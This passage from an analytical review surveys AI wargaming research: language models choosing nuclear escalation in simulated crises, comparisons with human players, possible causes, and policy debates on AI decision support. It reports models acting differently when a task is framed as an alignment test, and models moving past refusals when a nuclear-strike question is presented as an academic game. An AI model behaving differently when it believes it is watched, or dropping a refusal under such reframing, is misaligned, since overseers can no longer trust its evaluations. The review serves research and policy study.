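GPT-5.2 changed most between games with and without a deadline. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of other scenario details.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports a more controlled test in an abstract game about mutual insecurity. Four models played 80 games in each of four versions. War broke out in 65% of the baseline games, and in every game when the players knew the game would last exactly ten periods. Letting players communicate cut the rate to 42.5%. A known end date, which SIGNAL also had, seems to make war more likely in games between models.

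Language models recommended much less escalation in a test without an opponent. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models what a state should do in 76 escalation scenarios, each a single multiple-choice question. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9% of answers.

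Much of the gap with Payne's 95% comes from what each study counts. His games averaged about 31 decisions, and a game counted if either side made a single nuclear strike. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. The rules, scenarios and models also differed. Jensen and colleagues found that a model gave the same answer in all five runs of an escalation prompt only 43% of the time, which makes Payne's 21 games look like a very small sample. Payne says the sample is too small for robust statistical confidence in all his findings. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes AI players that at first avoided war altogether.

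### Newer models against people

A search up to December 2026 found no study that repeats the Stanford comparison using experts and current models. The closest, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), compared six models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with MBA students at US universities. The students had played four classroom simulations, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. Each group represented one country or organization and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round, from menus of three to six options.

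In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students from 25% (Grok) to 54% (Gemini) of the time. In the second round, this fell to between 16% and 33%. Random choice among three to six options would match the students 17–33% of the time, so the second-round agreement is hardly better than guessing.

Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people diverge as a crisis grows more complex. A simpler explanation is their prompt, which required each model to decide for all the actors, in both rounds, in a single answer. The students discussed the results of the first round before they chose again, while the models had to choose their second-round moves without seeing what the students had done. The study also seems to have had only one student group in each role, so it can't show how often two groups of people would have agreed, and without that it is hard to say whether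 54% is low.

Both students and models moved to more severe actions in the second round. In their explanations, the models emphasized stability and de-escalation, whereas those in Payne's games emphasized dominance and resolve. This difference may come more from the games than from the models, since players in these simulations chose sanctions, summits and patrols, while players in Payne's chose steps on a ladder to nuclear war.

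Simpler games allow cleaner comparisons. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, people and frontier models played repeated rock-paper-scissors against opponents with fixed, exploitable habits. The models spotted the patterns faster, probably because they tracked more of the opponent's past moves. Because they played better than people, they were less suitable as substitutes for human players.

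*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists fifteen studies since 2022 that compare models with people in strategic games, and all of them report some difference between the two. In one study, players tried to guess closest to a set fraction of the average guess, so a player who expects clever opponents should guess low. People guessed significantly lower against language models than against other people. Humans may therefore play differently in a wargame that includes models, an effect researchers can't detect when humans and models play separately, as in Stanford's games.

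## What can games played by AI show, and what should governments do with them?

Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models are evidence about the models but show very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. The published comparisons with human players mostly support this. But the argument doesn't cover leaders who take advice from AI, and neither SIGNAL nor the games between models measured how such advice changes a leader's decisions. Militaries already use AI for this kind of advice, and the public commitments of the United States and China to human control barely address it.

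### The category error

Reddie and Panda, who studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, start from the purpose of wargames, which is to see how people decide under pressure. Players bring the habits of their institutions, a tolerance for risk shaped by their careers, and beliefs they might never mention in an interview. Their reasons matter as much as their moves, so a good game ends with a debrief. Researchers might learn, for example, which intelligence players ignore or whether working in a team makes them more aggressive.

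A game between models has no human players. Panda and Reddie think calling it a wargame is a category error, because wargaming is "a method for studying human cognition under strategic conditions," not a search for the best strategy. They don't object to studying models for their own sake, which Payne calls machine psychology, but they do object to drawing conclusions about people from it, since people still seem likely to run any real nuclear war.

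Whether a model's choices are evidence about people depends not on a definition but on how well they track people's choices, and researchers can test that. When Reddie defended using the public in place of experts in SIGNAL, he argued that researchers could test the substitution, and someone who wants to use models can make the same argument. So far, models have done poorly on such tests. In the Stanford study, simulated teams of pacifists played much like simulated teams of sociopaths. Even a model that predicted experts' choices well might not help explain them, because the reasons it writes down may not be the experts' reasons.

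League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore, agree that games between models reveal little about how humans would fight. But they want the definition of a wargame to include any decision-maker, human or not. They expect teams of people and AI to make more strategic decisions in future, so they think it is worth studying how the AI tends to behave.

In a set of Napoleonic wargames run by League and Dawson, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model seemed to be repeating history instead of responding to the situation. League and Dawson point out that running the same model a thousand times wouldn't expose a bias like this, because every run could share it. To detect it, researchers need something outside the model to compare the results with.

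### Why models escalate

Panda and Reddie suspect that the cause is the training text. Classic works of nuclear strategy, such as those by Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn, are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat in a conventional one. Official statements add to the imbalance. Deterrence works only if the enemy believes the threat, so governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public and discuss their doubts in private, where no model can learn from them. Panda and Reddie call this a plausible explanation but say nobody can be sure how a model weighs its training text. They also ask strategists to write more about restraint, partly so that future models can learn from it.

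Schneider's team at Stanford suspects the same. "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay," Schneider told Politico, according to The Decoder. LeMay was a Cold War general known for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons.

Another possible cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers adjust a model according to people's ratings of its answers. Panda and Reddie find it reasonable to think, as Payne does, that this training encourages escalation. The earlier study by Rivera and colleagues offers some evidence against this. According to a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the most escalatory model in that study was the only one without this training. The brief concludes that the result underscores the importance of such training, but a single model can't settle the question either way.

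League and Dawson think the cause may lie in the games. They put two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, into a crisis over a disputed border and let the AI players set their own goals. The players avoided war but staged nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players still avoided war, without demonstrations. Finally, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

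Training text can't fully explain this change, because League and Dawson altered the game and not the text. But the text could still influence what a model does once it has a goal. If most of what a model has learned about winning a crisis involves threats, telling it to win may be enough to make it threaten.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that their results can't separate the explanations. Unlike Payne's players, theirs also had no assigned goal at first and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. The nuclear use in their third version suggests that models can escalate without a menu of violent options, but a menu might still make escalation more common.

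### How to separate the explanations

League and Dawson propose a larger experiment with one fixed version of a model and one scenario. They would vary whether players are given a goal or set their own, and whether players choose moves from a menu or write them freely. A few hundred games would show how much each feature matters and whether the two together matter more than either alone.

This design wouldn't test the training-text explanation, because all the games would use a model with the same training. To test that, researchers could take an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and train copies of it further on different material. One set of copies would train on books and articles about coercion and deterrence, another on the same amount of text about de-escalation and ending wars, and a third on unrelated history.

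Three kinds of text, two ways of setting goals and two ways of choosing moves give 12 combinations. With 100 games of each, or 1,200 in total, researchers would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of about 10 percentage points in nuclear use between two kinds of text. If an assigned goal raised nuclear use by the same amount in every set of copies, the result would favor League and Dawson's explanation. If it raised nuclear use mainly in the copies trained on coercion, both explanations would be partly right.

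Each set would need several separately trained copies, or one odd copy could produce the whole effect. A null result would also be fairly weak evidence, since a little extra training may not outweigh what the model had already learned.

The wording of the prompt would have to stay the same throughout, because models are very sensitive to it. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), all 20 models became less willing to start a war when the prompt described the task as an alignment test (a check of whether an AI system behaves as people intend). For nine of the models, the number of civilian victims replaced the chance of success as the most important factor.

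*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) isolates the effect of the prompt's wording. Nine models received the same record of nine rounds of an escalating crisis and chose only the tenth move. Several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine chose a move when the researchers presented the decision as part of an academic game. A model may therefore do things in a wargame that it would not recommend to an officer who asked for advice, so researchers who want to study that advice have to test it directly.

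### People who take advice from AI

Few people propose letting a language model launch missiles. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he added that such models already advise human strategists. The important question is how people use that advice, which a game between models can't show. They may follow a bad recommendation because they trust the machine too much, a tendency called automation bias, or ignore a good one because they trust it too little.

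This is why Rautenbach wants experimental wargames on decision-support AI. He worries that AI will change how people see their options and shorten the time they take to decide. His example is Lavender, an Israeli system that generated lists of targets in Gaza. Six unnamed intelligence officers said people sometimes spent as little as 20 seconds checking a target before approving a strike, though their account remains largely unverified.

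Comparing players with and without an AI adviser would show the adviser's overall effect, but not whether players were reacting to the advice or to the fact that it came from a machine. Researchers could test this by giving a third group the same advice from a human staff officer.

Some projects already put people and models in the same game. The CIA and In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, have run games in which people play with or against AI personas (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025, *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*). *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) evaluates an AI opponent in a game about a NATO crisis in the Arctic. An AI opponent differs from an AI adviser, though, because players know that the opponent's role is to make them fail.

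Panda and Reddie would use AI mostly behind the scenes, to write scenarios, prepare answers to questions that players are likely to ask, and find patterns in hundreds of pages of debrief notes. They would also let it help players think through what the adversary might do, which they say still keeps the study focused on the human decision-maker. That last use creates a problem for experiments, because an assistant that predicts aggressive adversaries may make players more aggressive too. Researchers who meant to study people alone would then be studying people with an AI adviser. Designers who add an assistant should run some games without it.

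CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a related experiment on how people respond to a rival's AI. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recruited 29 players with at least ten years of national security experience. The players led Green, a nuclear power whose ally had a territorial dispute with Purple, another nuclear power. The researchers scripted Purple's moves so that the crisis worsened over three rounds. In half of the experiment, they told players how capable Purple's AI was. In the other half, they said only that Purple had AI, not how much its leaders relied on it.

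The two groups chose responses of similar severity in the first round and gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk in later rounds. Their choices of military targets didn't differ significantly either. In the third round, after large conventional attacks, players who knew less about Purple's AI chose a significantly stronger response, though still a conventional one. Some argued that a hard blow would end the crisis.

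The similarities can't support CSIS's conclusion that AI is not inherently escalatory. Purple had AI in both groups, so the experiment made no comparison with a rival that lacked it. With about 15 players on each side, the study also had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was very large, such as 25% against 75%.

The one significant difference is weak evidence too. CSIS reports roughly six comparisons, and six independent comparisons would produce at least one significant result about one time in four even if AI knowledge had no effect. Players also discussed the crisis in their groups, so a few persuasive people could have swayed everyone in the room. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more players and a condition with no AI.

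### A ship in the Middle East

A real case from spring 2026 shows how AI advice can enter a crisis. During the war with Iran, a false US intelligence report indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program, and the military planned to intercept it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four anonymous sources. According to Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce the report. Mehta (2026) writes in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* that officials found the mistake shortly before the planned operation.

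Biddle's headline goes too far, since boarding a ship need not lead to war. One incident also doesn't show that AI makes such mistakes more common. In 1993 US intelligence wrongly claimed that another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and the US Navy followed it until an inspection found nothing. But the 2026 case shows that a false report can nearly lead to a military operation even with people in charge at every step. An experiment could test whether knowing that an analyst wrote a report with AI makes officers question it less or more.

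### What researchers want from governments

Lamparth and colleagues urge policymakers to be cautious about giving language models autonomy or following their strategic advice. The models differed from the experts and from one another, which is a good reason for caution about autonomy. The case against following their advice is less direct, because the researchers asked the models to imitate a committee rather than advise one.

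In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) called for more research on the safety and explainability of AI in wargames. In 2026 two of them, Mark Riedl and Glenn Matlin, demanded that before a wargame run by models informs policy, its sponsors produce a safety case that outsiders can audit. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

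For a wargame, the argument would have to link the game to the decision it is supposed to inform. An agency that wanted to use simulated generals to choose between two missile systems should at least show that they react to a change in weapons as real generals do. The Stanford models could not have met this standard. It is reasonable for a game that could influence a war plan, though it might seem excessive for a classroom exercise.

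Others are keener to spread the technology. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that cheap AI tools would let academics, citizens and civil servants run analytical games and bring more ideas into foreign policy. These positions can be partly reconciled, because the need for validation depends on what a game is used for. People can judge a new idea on its merits, so a game that produces one needs little validation, but a game used to produce a probability is useless unless someone has validated it.

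### The Pentagon and the AI companies

In 2026 the US government's dispute with Anthropic made the military use of language models a public issue. A Pentagon memo of January 9 called for contracts that let the military use AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the government designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026).

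Reddie discussed the dispute in the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab's podcast episode *The AI-DOD Standoff and the Future of Autonomous Weapons at the Pentagon* with Sarah Shoker, a researcher at his lab who previously led OpenAI's geopolitics team. He thought ordinary contract law offered enough remedies. The Pentagon could have renegotiated, let the contract expire, or ended it early and paid a penalty. He also thought the argument over autonomous weapons was misleading about how the military used Anthropic's model, which was mostly for office work. He ranks military uses of AI in order of increasing concern, from logistics and sorting intelligence, through drafting plans and selecting targets, to weapons that attack without a human decision.

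Shoker called the designation government overreach but considered Anthropic's two exceptions a low bar, since they largely repeat existing US policy. She worries more about language models in decision-support systems. US forces could reportedly select 1,000 targets a day in Iran with the help of AI, and she doubted that people could check them properly at that pace. A single team working around the clock would have less than 90 seconds per target. Several teams would have longer, and neither Shoker nor Reddie knew how much of the work the language model did. It might combine intelligence from several databases, or just make them easier for officers to search.

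### Sharing information with rivals

Shoker and Reddie had worked together before, on the 2023 workshop that OpenAI held with the Berkeley lab. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) recommends steps that governments and AI companies could take without a treaty, including crisis hotlines, joint tabletop exercises, and sharing incident information and safety test results. Voluntary measures are quicker to arrange than treaties and easier to revise as the technology changes, but they are also easier to abandon.

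The main obstacle is secrecy. If League and Dawson are right that a government can gain an advantage by learning how its rival's AI gives advice, each side has a reason to hide its own systems. But in CSIS's third round, uncertainty about a rival's AI seemed to make players act more aggressively. If a larger experiment confirmed this, governments would have a selfish reason to reveal something about how they use AI, though not necessarily which models they use or what advice those models give.

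The United States and China have made some progress in talking to each other. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's account of their meeting. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as reported in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy.

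They discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. China's account did include a much more general promise that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

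Even a written agreement in Bessent's terms would not have prevented the mistake about the Chinese ship, because humans were involved throughout. It would be more useful there for each military to require that someone confirm an AI-assisted report from original sources before its forces act on it. The two governments could compare how they carry out those checks without revealing their models.
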